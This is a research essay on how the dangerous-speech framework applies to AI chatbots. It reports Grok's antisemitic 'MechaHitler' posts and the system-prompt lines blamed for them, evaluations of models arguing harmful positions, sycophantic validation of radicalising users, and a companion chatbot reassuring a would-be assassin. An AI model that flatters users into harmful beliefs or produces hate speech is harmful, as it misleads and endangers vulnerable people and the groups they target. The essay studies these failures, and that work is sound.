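The podcast was the occasion for the message but contributed nothing to its content. If xAI's account is right, the sentiment came from whoever changed the prompt, the model generated the words, and the company refused to be the principal. Readers that Wednesday saw only the Grok account, so an analyst judging the danger that morning would have had to find out how much X users trusted Grok on South Africa. Many of them probably trusted it less after it brought up genocide in reply to a question about baseball.

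### The antisemitic posts of July 2025

The July posts are harder to attribute to a speaker, because users helped to produce them. On Friday 4 July, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". Over the weekend, the company instructed Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated, and to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased. By Tuesday 8 July, Grok was calling itself "MechaHitler", after a video game character.

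NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) describes a widely viewed thread in which Grok claimed to identify a woman in a screenshot, tagged an X account, and accused its owner of celebrating the deaths of white children in the recent Texas floods. The account seems unrelated to the woman, and NPR found what appears to be the video in the screenshot, posted on TikTok as early as 2021. Grok then pointed to the account's surname, "Steinberg". When users asked Grok what it meant, it replied with stereotypes about Jews.

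Andrew Torba, founder of the far-right social network Gab, passed the news on with the words "Incredible things are happening." Under his post, a user asked Grok which historical figure would be best suited to deal with "this problem", meaning Jewish people. Grok replied with Adolf Hitler's name and the claim that he would "handle it decisively". Torba was a second speaker in the old sense because he carried a message to an audience that was likely to welcome it. The new element was that Grok, the first source, could then reply under his post and produce something worse.

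xAI gave its full explanation that weekend. An update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had brought back some outdated instructions, which stayed active for 16 hours, until roughly three the next afternoon. After removing and testing instructions one at a time, engineers blamed three. One told Grok to tell it like it is and be "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and a third to reply like a human and keep things engaging. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI said that these lines had made Grok reinforce whatever leanings users had already shown in a thread, including hate speech. Musk had given a shorter account on 9 July, that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts".

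The company also insisted that the fault was "independent of the underlying language model" (KOST 103.5, *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts*, 2025). This may be true, and it is a good reason not to treat the model as the speaker. The same model with different instructions can produce a very different persona, and readers respond to the persona.

xAI published the apology on the Grok account, in the same feed as the chatbot's replies, so a casual reader could hardly tell which posts a person had written. Willison (2025), a software developer, quoted it on a personal blog and credited it to "@grok, presumably trying to explain Mecha-Hitler", whereas Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025) presented it as an official company statement. The account was soon answering trolls again, and one reply said that the outdated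 code had turned "me into an unwitting echo for extremist posts".

### How regulators responded in July and afterward

Poland and Turkey reacted within a day. On 9 July, Poland's digital minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, wrote to the European Commission requesting an investigation under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, according to Agence Europe's *Poland officially asks EU to use DSA to investigate anti-Semitic posts*. Grok had also insulted Polish politicians. Gawkowski told a radio station that freedom of speech "belongs to humans, not to artificial intelligence".

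The same day, an Ankara court blocked some of Grok's posts, about 50 according to the law scholar Yaman Akdeniz. Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025) calls this a world first. The court acted to protect religious values, President Erdoğan and the republic's founder from insult, rather than to protect Jews from violence. Prosecutors also opened an investigation, according to Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025).

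The Commission moved more slowly. It contacted X that week and called in xAI representatives the following Monday, Kolodny reported in *Musk's xAI faces European scrutiny over Grok's 'horrific' antisemitic posts*. On 19 September it sent X a formal request for information that covered the antisemitic posts, according to IT-Online. In November a Commission spokesman called Grok's output "appalling" and told Foo that X had an obligation to act against the risks (*EU is in touch with X regarding hate speech content on Grok*, 2025).

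A formal investigation of X's use of Grok followed in January 2026, after users had made sexualized images of real people with it. It was still open in December 2026, when Vergnolle (2026) pointed out in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that none of X's three annual risk reports had mentioned Grok. Vergnolle argues that X should have assessed Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system. The Commission can pursue X on this basis without deciding who was speaking on 8 July, because the law requires large platforms to manage the risks of what they host and build into their services.

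### User or provider?

Others had to argue about who was speaking. In the Washington Post's *X ordered its Grok chatbot to 'tell like it is.'* (2025), Stanford law professor Nate Persily asked whether Grok's rants came from users prodding it en masse or from instructions that were flawed all along.

A week after the posts, two expert witnesses disagreed before an Australian tribunal, where X was challenging a regulator's demand for information about extremist material. The Guardian's *AI chatbot 'MechaHitler' could be making content considered violent extremism* (2025) reports that the economist Chris Berg, testifying for X, said the decisive intent is that of the user who prompts the model. The law professor Nicolas Suzor, testifying for the regulator, said there was human influence "all the way down", including Musk's efforts to make Grok less "woke". The tribunal ruled on the regulator's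 power to ask questions and did not resolve this dispute.

Jonathan Hall, who reviews terrorism legislation for the British government, sides more with Berg. He told Index on Censorship for *The ethics of AI-generated content and who (or what) is responsible* (2025) that prompts influence a model's text so heavily that it is hard to see how an engineer upstream could be liable. Tanya Goodin, who runs an ethics consultancy, replied that companies design and build the chatbot and choose its training data, so they have to take responsibility.

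Hall's argument fits the May episode poorly, since people asked Grok about baseball and it answered about South Africa. It fits the July episode better, because neo-Nazi accounts goaded Grok into recommending a second Holocaust. But those prompts worked as well as they did because xAI had instructed Grok to match the tone of the people it was answering, which made it "too compliant", apparently by accident. Engadget also reports that some of the Nazi references came without any prompting.

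Experiments could help settle the dispute. xAI's engineers removed instructions to see which ones produced the posts, and an outsider with access could also keep the instructions fixed and vary the prompts. If removing either the instructions or the hostile prompts stops the Hitler replies, both were necessary, and it makes little sense to assign each a percentage of the authorship.

Courts have mostly looked for someone to hold responsible for the words, whom Goffman calls the principal. After Air Canada's website chatbot wrongly promised a grieving passenger a discount, the airline tried to avoid that role by arguing that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity". A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay.

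In September 2025, the Hamburg Regional Court went further in a case about Grok. The chatbot had replied to a German user that Campact, a campaigning association, got a large share of its money from the federal government. Campact denied taking any, and xAI offered no evidence for the claim. LG Hamburg (2025) barred xAI from repeating it, on pain of a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The court held that xAI operates Grok's account and had made the statement its own by presenting it there. It also reasoned that users would give the claim extra weight because the chatbot describes its statements as based on facts.

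That second line of reasoning comes close to the question Benesch's speaker element is meant to answer. But it is still a judge's assumption about readers, and experiments on persuasion would have to test whether people find a machine more believable.

xAI itself prefers to put the responsibility on users, at least for illegal images: in July 2026 it sued a South Carolina man for allegedly using Grok to make child sexual abuse material, while fighting claims that it is liable for such images itself, as Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, describes. A company can win or lose that argument without changing how a frightened reader responds to its chatbot.

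### Whose influence to examine

An analyst should start from what the audience can see. The right candidate changes with the way a reply reaches its readers:

| How readers meet the text | Whose influence the analyst should examine |
|---|---|
| A chatbot answers one user in private | The persona, plus the provider if the user knows and trusts it |
| An automated account replies in public | The account, plus the company or public figure that readers associate with it |
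| A person posts generated text under their own name | That person, since readers don't know a model was involved |
| Fake accounts post generated text | The neighbors, veterans or clergy the accounts pretend to be |
| A party or ministry runs its own chatbot | The party or ministry |
| Someone reposts a reply and credits the chatbot | Both the reposter and the chatbot |

The model never appears in the right-hand column because readers rarely know which version is running, and they can't trust or distrust a version they have never heard of. The user who wrote the prompt appears only as a person who posts the text. In a private conversation, that user is also the audience, so their status as a speaker doesn't need measuring.

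The Dangerous Speech Project also uses the five elements to plan ways of making speech less dangerous. A provider can matter for that purpose even if readers have never heard of it, since only the provider could have removed the instructions behind the July posts. That is a reason to contact the company, but it shouldn't raise the score for influence.

In some cases, an analyst cannot attribute a message's influence to a single speaker. Suppose a village elder forwards a screenshot of a chatbot's warning about the people across the river, and adds that even the machine admits it. Some villagers will believe the elder, some will believe the chatbot because it has no family ties to either village, and some will be convinced only because the two agree. The framework has no rule for combining these sources of influence. An analyst could ask a few villagers what persuaded them, or compare their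 reactions to the warning with and without the chatbot's name on it.

In a public thread, the same words can also have different speakers for different readers, as the framework defines a speaker. Readers of the exchange under Torba's post saw Torba, the user who asked the question and Grok's answer together. A Gab supporter may have enjoyed the answer mainly because Torba approved of it, while someone who had used Grok for months to check facts may have taken it more seriously than anything Torba could write.

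## How much influence does a machine speaker have?

In Benesch's dangerous speech framework, a speaker's influence comes from office, charisma, fame, control over resources or closeness to the audience. A chatbot can't withhold people's wages or lead their prayers, and any office it seems to hold belongs to the ministry or company that runs it. Of these sources of influence, it could acquire only closeness by itself, since some people talk to the same persona every day for months.

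Other qualities may replace the missing ones. Şimşek (2026), in *Safeguarding Access to Reliable Information in the Age of AI*, points out that generated text often has the style of expert writing without the checks of journalism or scholarship. Şimşek also lists flattery, tailoring to the user's views, and human touches such as a name or the word "I". A machine may also seem neutral because it has no obvious side in a local quarrel.

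There is almost no direct evidence on whether chatbot messages make violence more acceptable, which is the kind of influence that matters in Benesch's framework. Researchers have tested many times whether models will write harmful messages and whether they can shift political opinions, and people often cite those results as evidence of influence. But a model may write a call for violence that convinces nobody, and one that changes people's minds about pensions may still be unable to make them accept a lynching.

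### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports the largest set of experiments on the subject. In these experiments, 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a fixed position, and rated it again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. In the average condition, people agreed 9.4 points more afterward than a control group that had no such conversation.

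Part of the effect came from the conversation itself. Some participants only read a 200-word message by OpenAI's GPT-4o. The message changed their minds too, but talking with the model was 41 percent more persuasive, and the gap was 52 percent for the larger GPT-4.5. Someone who sees a forwarded screenshot of a chatbot's warning is probably influenced less than the person who questioned the chatbot and got an answer to every doubt.

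The researchers also compared eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. Telling the model to offer facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was simply told to be persuasive. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. The claims also became less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was asked for facts, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people, because a model explicitly told to invent facts was no more persuasive than one that wasn't.

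Speed and volume contribute a great deal to a model's influence. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with human persuaders in about 19,000 conversations. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for cash. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the models moved opinions by 4.6 points more. A debater took a minute and a half to write a 54-word reply, while the models produced 294 words almost at once. When limited to the debaters' pace and length, the models did no better than debaters who had practiced against them.

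Apparent expertise is therefore the best-supported substitute for office or charisma. The models persuaded people much as a very well-read stranger with an immediate answer to any question would. Listeners were also bad at noticing errors. The share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated with the listener's sense that the other side had lied or made things up. A false report that a neighboring group is stockpiling weapons would presumably become more persuasive with the same abundance of detail, such as dates, quantities and the color of the trucks.

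The public has worried about personal tailoring more than the evidence warrants. In the 2025 experiments, giving a model information about the user added only 0.4 points on average, and no method of doing so added more than one. A smaller study in *Nature Human Behaviour* the same year seems to contradict this, but its result compares a tailored model with human opponents. Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 Americans debate either another person or GPT-4, and gave some opponents personal details such as the participant's age, education and politics. When GPT-4 had those details, the odds that a participant would end up agreeing more with their opponent were 81 percent higher than in debates with a person. The 0.4 points compare a model with and without tailoring, so they isolate what tailoring adds, and they come from a far larger sample. Neither study gave a model the long record of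 a user's fears and grudges that a companion chatbot may have after a year.

The effect of a single conversation mostly wears off. In the 2025 experiments, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. For the later study, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted 2,782 participants again after five to ten months. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. All these persuaders were strangers to their listeners, and the researchers caution that the machines' lead may not extend to people whom an audience already knows and trusts. Nobody in these experiments talked to the same chatbot for months, so the results don't show whether familiarity would eventually give a chatbot the kind of influence a village elder has.

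### Do people discount what they know is a machine?

One objection is that people will dismiss a chatbot's warning once they know a program wrote it, leaving little for the speaker element to measure. Some research supports this. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as written by an AI, especially compared with arguments attributed to a human expert. In another experiment, people liked vaccine messages less when they thought an AI had written them rather than a health authority. Şimşek cites a 2025 survey across six countries in which only 12 percent of respondents were comfortable with news made entirely by AI.

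These results show what people think of machine-written messages, which can differ from the messages' effect on their opinions. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) measured that effect by showing 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o in favor of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants read that an expert AI model had written the message, some read that a human policy expert had, and the rest read nothing about the author. Support rose by 9.7 points on average, and the labels made no significant difference, although nearly everyone in the AI group believed the label.

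Given the margin of error, the AI label could have reduced influence by up to three points compared with a human expert's name, and by less than two compared with no label. Older participants responded somewhat worse to the AI label than to the human one. The label also called the AI an expert, so a blunter label might have reduced influence more.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports a newer experiment with live conversations and a plainer label. In it, 1,500 British adults talked with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies on behalf of a campaign. Support rose by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent one, a difference well within the margin of error. The chatbot persuaded people even though they knew it was an AI. In every group, 98 or 99 percent of participants said afterward that they had been talking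 to one, so the label added almost no information.

A third group saw the label and also read the chatbot's instructions, which told it to argue for the policy and hide that goal. Their support rose by 6.3 points, about half as much. They argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative. So people do discount a chatbot when they learn that somebody is using it to persuade them, which fits the earlier point that readers respond to the intentions they attribute to a model. Participants learned about the goal, the method and the concealment together, so the experiment can't show which of these put them on guard.

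This partly supports the objection in the case of a propagandist's chatbot, though half of the effect remained even there. The objection is much weaker when neither the user nor the provider wanted a dangerous message. If a chatbot repeats a rumor because its training made those words likely, there are no secret instructions to disclose.

Trust is also a poor guide to influence, and an analyst who relies on it can underestimate how much a chatbot sways people. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take their side. Some saw a banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. The warning slightly lowered their trust in the chatbot and their opinion of its objectivity. It didn't reliably make them less sure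 they were right or more willing to apologize, although the results can't rule out a small benefit.

This is probably the most relevant labelling study for dangerous speech, even though it studied private quarrels. In the other experiments, a machine argued for a policy, often against the listener's view. But a machine may instead agree with someone who has a grievance against a neighboring group, and a warning about flattery may not help much.

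### Will a model write the message?

All this assumes that a model will produce a harmful message. Kowal, Timm and colleagues tested this in *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) by instructing models to persuade a user of 600 statements, ranging from harmless opinions to calls for mass murder. GPT-4o, also one of the models tested, played the user and judged whether each reply attempted to persuade. Its judgments agreed with those of human raters 84 percent of the time.

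GPT-4o tried to persuade the user of 59 out of 100 plainly harmful statements, but it refused every request for direct help with the same acts. Its safety training evidently covered helping with a crime much better than persuading someone else to commit one. Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to persuade the user in around 30 percent of these cases, and OpenAI's o3 almost always refused.

In February 2026, Kowal, Timm and colleagues repeated their test with newer models in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried to persuade anyone of the plainly harmful statements. Google's Gemini 3 Pro did so about 90 percent of the time when it reasoned only briefly before answering, and about 25 percent when it reasoned at length. Rates for earlier Gemini versions had also varied with no clear trend, so the February figures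 are weak evidence about any later model.

The near-zero rates are encouraging, but they cover only statements that hardly anyone would find reasonable. Dangerous speech often looks more like a conspiracy theory, in which a group has a secret plan and must be stopped. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused to argue for conspiracy theories only 15 to 20 percent of the time. A model could therefore almost always refuse to argue for mass murder and still write the kind of rumor that precedes it. The test also covers only models told to persuade, whereas a chatbot may include a dangerous claim in its answer to an ordinary question.

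These tests can't show how often an attempt to persuade would succeed, since no human took part. Google's evaluation of Gemini 3 Pro also left success uncertain. According to Kowal and colleagues, the company reported that the model was more likely to attempt manipulation than its predecessors, but that it had no evidence of greater success. The measured odds of changing a belief had roughly doubled on average, but there were so few data points that the increase could have been chance.

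### From changing opinions to accepting violence

None of the experiments with human participants measured whether a chatbot made violence more acceptable to them. Kowal and colleagues point out that nobody can ethically test persuasion on topics like terrorism with real people. An analyst therefore has to extrapolate from results on policy opinions, which works better for some parts of Benesch's definition than for others.

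Evidence from the policy experiments applies best to dangerous messages that only report a threat, such as claims that children are missing or that a neighboring group is arming. The experiments show that models are good at getting people to accept a stream of claims, true or false. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite research in which models persuaded people to adopt conspiracy beliefs. Condoning violence is itself an attitude, so experiments on attitudes at least measure the right kind of outcome.

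The extrapolation is much weaker for approval of violence itself, because the researchers chose issues on which people could be moved. Gallegos and colleagues picked policies that most Americans had no settled view about, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr picked 60 issues on which chatbots had already done well. Few people have strong feelings about importing prescription drugs, but nearly everyone learned as a child not to kill. Moving someone's support for drug imports from 50 to 60 is no evidence that the same chatbot could move their approval of violence from 0 to 10.

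Average effects may hide effects on the most susceptible members of an audience, who matter most in the dangerous speech framework. If a chatbot greatly increased one person's acceptance of violence and had no effect on 999 others, the average would barely change, and an experiment with a few thousand participants would almost certainly miss the effect.

Violence is even further from what researchers have measured. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, involving 14,779 people in total, in which models urged British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. In the larger experiment, a conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. But the instructions and models that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. Supplying facts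 was among the best ways to change attitudes but the least effective of eight strategies for getting people to sign.

Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that findings about attitudes may generalize poorly to behavior. But they had only 15 conditions to compare in one experiment and eight in the other, so they could easily have missed a moderate correlation. The models changed attitudes mostly among people who didn't yet support the petition, but they increased signing mostly among people who were already sympathetic. This finding is more troubling for dangerous speech, because a susceptible audience is also partly convinced before the message arrives. Still, signing a petition takes a minute and carries no risk, so it would be reckless to infer from it how many sympathizers would join a mob.

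Little research covers rival groups, and most of it concerns feelings milder than fear or hatred. In *The persuasive power of large language models*, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) had 403 Americans debate GPT-4o, which they believed was either an American or a Chinese chatbot. Before the conversation, participants thought the supposedly Chinese chatbot had less goodwill and integrity, but it changed their opinions about as much as the supposedly American one did. This suggests that labelling a chatbot as a rival's does little to protect people from being persuaded by it. However, the topics were government surveillance and whether social media makes people stupid, and neither gave participants a reason to fear or hate the Chinese.

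Other researchers have tried to use AI to make groups less hostile to each other. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), Democrats and Republicans spent five minutes with a chatbot that played a typical supporter of the other party and explained how that side thinks about immigration. A control group debated cats and dogs. *GroupEnvoy* (2026), which describes a chatbot that speaks for an absent group, cites earlier work in Afghanistan in which an AI facilitator reduced prejudice between ethnic groups during online discussions. These studies show that a machine can change how people feel about a group they dislike. A machine may also be able to increase hostility, since there is no clear reason to think the effect only works in the friendly direction.

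Researchers could test whether chatbots change attitudes to violence without making anybody more violent. They could recruit people who already say that violence against some group would be justified, have a chatbot argue against it, and measure the change. A large drop in support for violence would mean that these attitudes can change about as easily as opinions on drug imports. If the chatbot barely changed them, analysts would have good reason to discount the policy experiments. Talking people out of violence may be easier or harder than talking them into it, but the test would still be better than guessing from petitions.

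Until then, analysts can reasonably assume that a chatbot can make a false claim about a group believable to many people, at least for a while. They have no basis for quantifying how much the chatbot would raise those people's acceptance of violence.

### The same words with different readers

A model's persuasiveness depends on how it is trained and used, so a ranking of models by persuasiveness would be unstable even before considering the reader. In the 2025 experiments, two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. Hackenburg and colleagues also took a small free model that can run on a laptop, had it draft at least a dozen replies at each turn, and used a second model to pick the most persuasive one. Its effect rose from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a much larger commercial model.

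Persuasion varies more between readers than between models. In the 2025 experiments, people who initially disagreed with the model's position moved by 15.2 points on average, compared with 9.4 for all participants, partly because their views started further from that position. In the contest with human debaters, the machines' lead was larger among people who knew little about the issue. Liu and colleagues found that participants with collective narcissism, a defensive, inflated pride in their country, changed their minds less whichever chatbot they talked to.

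That last result could mislead an analyst, because people with this kind of pride could plausibly be a susceptible audience. The chatbot in the experiment argued against what they already believed, so their resistance to it doesn't suggest that they would resist a chatbot that told them outsiders were plotting against the nation.

A reader's history with a chatbot probably also affects how much influence it has, though the experiments couldn't measure this. A chatbot might tell two people in the same town that a minority is hiding weapons. One is a retired teacher who is using it for the first time and has just seen it get the name of the town's river wrong. The other is a farmer who has used it for a year, and whose goats survived because it identified their disease from a description. The teacher may dismiss the warning. The farmer has good reason to trust the chatbot about goats, and may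 not notice that this is no reason to trust it about weapons.

To judge influence in a case like this, an analyst would have to ask what each person uses the chatbot for, how often it has been right, and what they think it wants. It also matters whom else they could ask, since the teacher may have a friend in the minority and the farmer may not. The analyst should record how much they say they trust the chatbot but, given the experiment with warning banners, shouldn't rely on their answers. It would be better to compare how similar residents react to a harmless local claim when it comes from the chatbot, from a neighbor and from an unnamed source.

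## Who is the audience of a private conversation with a chatbot?

The audience element of Benesch's framework assumes a group that exists before the message and doesn't change much while the speaker is talking. For example, an analyst can learn a good deal about a radio station's listeners before it broadcasts a rumor by asking them what they fear, whom they blame and what they heard last week.

In a private conversation with a chatbot, the audience is one person, who asked for the text and wrote half of the conversation. Outsiders usually don't know who that person is. The person may become more willing to accept a dangerous message as the conversation goes on, because of what the chatbot has already written.

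### An audience of one

The small size of the audience is the easiest of these problems to solve. Analysts already judge a message by its most susceptible readers, so they don't need a whole crowd to be persuadable. The Dangerous Speech Project describes a lone attacker either as the most susceptible member of a larger group or as an individual "audience" who commits violence alone. A chatbot user fits the idea of an individual audience very well.

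Timothy McVeigh also read *The Turner Diaries* alone, but thousands of other people could read the same novel, and an analyst could get a copy and consider what sort of person it might move. A chatbot's reply may only ever have one reader. If the analyst knows who that is, they only have to judge how susceptible that person is. Otherwise, they have to imagine everyone who might plausibly have typed the same prompt and judge the reply by its effect on the most susceptible of them.

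Two careful analysts can rate the same reply differently if they know different things about the user. Suppose a chatbot gives a vivid account of why one ethnic group fears another. An employee of the provider who can see that the user is a student writing an essay may reasonably call the reply harmless. An outsider who has only the reply should consider that a frightened villager could have asked the same question.

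The user's prompts are also evidence of what the user already believes. Someone who asks what the new families in town are plotting probably suspects them already, and may have told the chatbot things that a radio listener wouldn't tell a researcher. But people also write fiction, play devil's advocate and test a chatbot's limits, so hostile prompts don't always reflect the user's views.

### When the chatbot agrees

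Language models tend to agree with their users, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. Companies train them partly to please people, and people like hearing that they are right. *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan, 2026) cites an analysis of 47,000 conversations in which ChatGPT was ten times more likely to respond affirmatively than critically. Many of those conversations were presumably about harmless things, but OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o over concerns that its agreeableness was validating negative emotions and reinforcing harmful beliefs.

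Agreement can make a person more susceptible by small steps. Suppose a man types that he doesn't trust the families who have moved into the next street, and the chatbot replies that his concern is understandable. He takes this as confirmation and asks what they might be hiding. A chatbot inclined to agree will accept the premise and suggest a few possibilities. Ten exchanges later he asks how the neighbors should protect themselves, and a reply about forming a patrol, which he would have found absurd an hour earlier, seems like common sense. Hardly any of the early replies would count as dangerous speech if an analyst read them separately.

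An analysis from GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, describes the same process across many sessions. Each conversation starts where the last one ended, so the user doesn't notice how far the boundary has moved. People also adjust their self-image to fit what they have already said and accepted.

The Dangerous Speech Project recognizes something similar in human speech. Language that binds the members of a group to each other or to their leader can make other messages more dangerous, even if it isn't dangerous in itself. The project's example is telling people that they belong to one family. A companion chatbot that tells a user it loves them may have much the same effect, even though their "group" has only one human member.

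An analyst can normally assess the message and the audience separately and then combine the results. This is harder in a chat, because the user's suspicions influence the replies and the replies influence the user's suspicions. Suppose that 1 percent of conversations contain a dangerous reply and 1 percent involve a susceptible user. If the two were unrelated, about one conversation in 10,000 would involve both. If the chatbot gives dangerous replies only to people whose fearful prompts invite them, the figure could be as high as one in 100. A provider could then truthfully report a low average rate of dangerous replies even though nearly all of them went to susceptible users.

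### Testing chatbots with an invented user

Dukić and colleagues at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organization that studies extremism, tested how ten chatbots respond to someone who is becoming radicalized. Six were general-purpose chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Three were companions, Character.AI, Replika and Nomi, which their makers market for friendship or romance. The tenth was Arya, the chatbot of the far-right network Gab.

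Two analysts held separate conversations with each chatbot about antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants. On each topic they played a curious user, then a convinced one, then one who wanted to act. This made 180 conversations of ten turns each, or 1,800 replies. The analysts opened every conversation with two fixed prompts, then followed a loose script and improvised. Both analysts scored every reply from 1 (no risk) to 5 (critical risk).

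Arya scored 4 or 5 in 162 of its 180 replies. The other nine chatbots did so in 54 of 1,620 replies, or one in 30, and ChatGPT and Claude never did. Companion chatbots produced 33 of those 54 replies, but 22 of the 33 came from Nomi. Gemini, which is not a companion, produced 14, more than Replika and Character.AI combined. The figures are therefore better evidence about particular products than about companions as a class.

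The scores also suggest that agreement builds up over a conversation with some chatbots but not all. Excluding Arya, the average rose from 1.6 in the first turn to 2.1 in the tenth. Claude's average didn't change, while Nomi's rose by 1.5 points. Tech and Social Cohesion's *Inside the Chatbot Extremism Loop* describes a conversation about the supposed harm that feminism does to men, in which Nomi gradually conceded over ten exchanges and ended with "I will no longer defend feminism". After one of the nine chatbots agreed uncritically, its next reply did the same 39 percent of the time, compared with about a quarter of the time after a reply that clearly challenged the user.

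Part of the rise probably comes from the method. The analysts pressed harder once a chatbot began to validate a harmful idea, so chatbots that did so early faced tougher prompts afterwards. The researchers had also set up the companions as loyal, edgy and judgment-free friends, which is unlikely to have encouraged them to object. Most importantly, the experiment included no susceptible users, because the analysts wrote the user's half of the conversation. The scores therefore show that some chatbots give way under pressure, but not whether a real user would have become more willing to accept violence.

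An analyst also cannot treat a high score as a finding of dangerous speech, because some of the high-risk replies urged the user to take legal political action or to withdraw into communities of like-minded men. Dukić and colleagues report that none of the chatbots encouraged violence and that even Arya argued strongly against it. Yet according to Tech and Social Cohesion, Arya also told a user worried about crime by migrants to "Arm your household now" and recommended "a patrol group of trusted White men". A reply that presents migrants as a physical threat and tells a frightened man to meet them with guns would rank high under Benesch's framework, even if it did not call for an attack and regardless of what the chatbot said about staying within the law.

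The Christchurch Call Foundation and Digital Public Square are building a benchmark, a standard test for comparing models, that covers similar conversations. *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* (Windeler and Rice) describes its three stages. The team first uses publicly available intelligence about real extremists to write scenarios that resemble what a vulnerable user might type. A panel then checks the scenarios for realism; its members include people who work with those leaving violent movements. Finally, a simulated user talks to the chatbot, and judges score the conversation against a rubric that experts helped define. The team will compare AI judges with human ones, using the experts' verdicts as the standard. It has published the design and promised results for later in 2026.

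Scoring whole conversations makes sense because earlier turns can make a mild reply matter a great deal. The planned scenarios are also close to dangerous speech, since they include glorifying terrorist attacks and justifying violence as an answer to ideological grievances. But a simulated user becomes more extreme only in the ways its designers expect a person to, so the benchmark will share the main weakness of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's test.

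### Jaswant Singh Chail and the Queen

On Christmas morning in 2021, a police officer arrested 19-year-old Jaswant Singh Chail in the private grounds of Windsor Castle. Chail wore a metal mask, carried a loaded crossbow and said he was there to kill the Queen. He had spent much of that month talking to a Replika companion chatbot called Sarai.

The Queen was an individual, so the case falls under Benesch's framework only if she stood for a group. The Dangerous Speech Project gives the example of George Soros, whom Hungary's government attacked both as a man and as a Jew with money and influence. *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (2023) records that Chail wanted revenge for the 1919 massacre in Amritsar, in which British troops killed Indian civilians, and for people humiliated or killed because of their race. He also had wider ideas about destroying old empires. According to the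 Slough Observer, he wrote in his journal that if the Queen was "unobtainable", he would "go for" the "prince" as a "suitable figurehead".

Chail's willingness to shoot the Queen's son in her place is good evidence that he targeted her as a symbol, because a personal grudge against her would have given him no reason to shoot her son. It is less clear what group she symbolized. Chail wasn't trying to kill British people in general, and he wrote that he would try not to kill any guards. The group is most likely the royal family, whose inherited rank sets them apart and clearly meant something to him. That probably satisfies the rule, though the fit is weaker than in the Soros example, where the message endangers millions of people who have never met him.

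The chatbot's words are harder to classify. On 5 December, Chail told it he was an assassin and asked whether it still loved him. On 13 December he asked if it thought he was mad, and it said no. On 17 December he named the Queen as his target. On 22 December he asked whether he could go after her earlier than planned, and the chatbot reassured him that this would be alright.

That reassurance is the best candidate for dangerous speech in the exchange. By then the conversation contained the plan and the target's name, and the chatbot, a companion Chail loved, had approved a change to the timetable. Yet the reply contained no hallmark of dangerous speech. As far as the judge's account shows, the chatbot never described the royal family as a threat or as less than human. Chail supplied all the hostility, and an analyst shown only the reassurance would have no reason to call it inflammatory.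 The reply still seems to fall within the definition, but only if the analyst reads it together with what Chail had written.

Chail's doubts show how the exchange could wear down his resistance. On 18 December he told the chatbot that it loved him only because of its programming, and it answered that it was "a robot through and through". The next day it told him their love was real. The judge accepted that Chail sometimes tested reality in this way and then ignored the results. One psychiatrist thought that loneliness and depression made him particularly vulnerable to the chatbot's apparent encouragement. Another, instructed by the prosecution, thought its supportive programming might have reinforced his intentions.

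The same chatbot also helped to stop Chail. On 11 December it had told him that his purpose was to live. He told the police that he remembered this while hiding in the castle grounds and gave himself up, and the judge accepted his account. An analyst who scored the persona as a whole, rather than each reply separately, would therefore have to weigh the reassurance of 22 December against the earlier reply that may have ended the attack.

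### Deaths outside the definition

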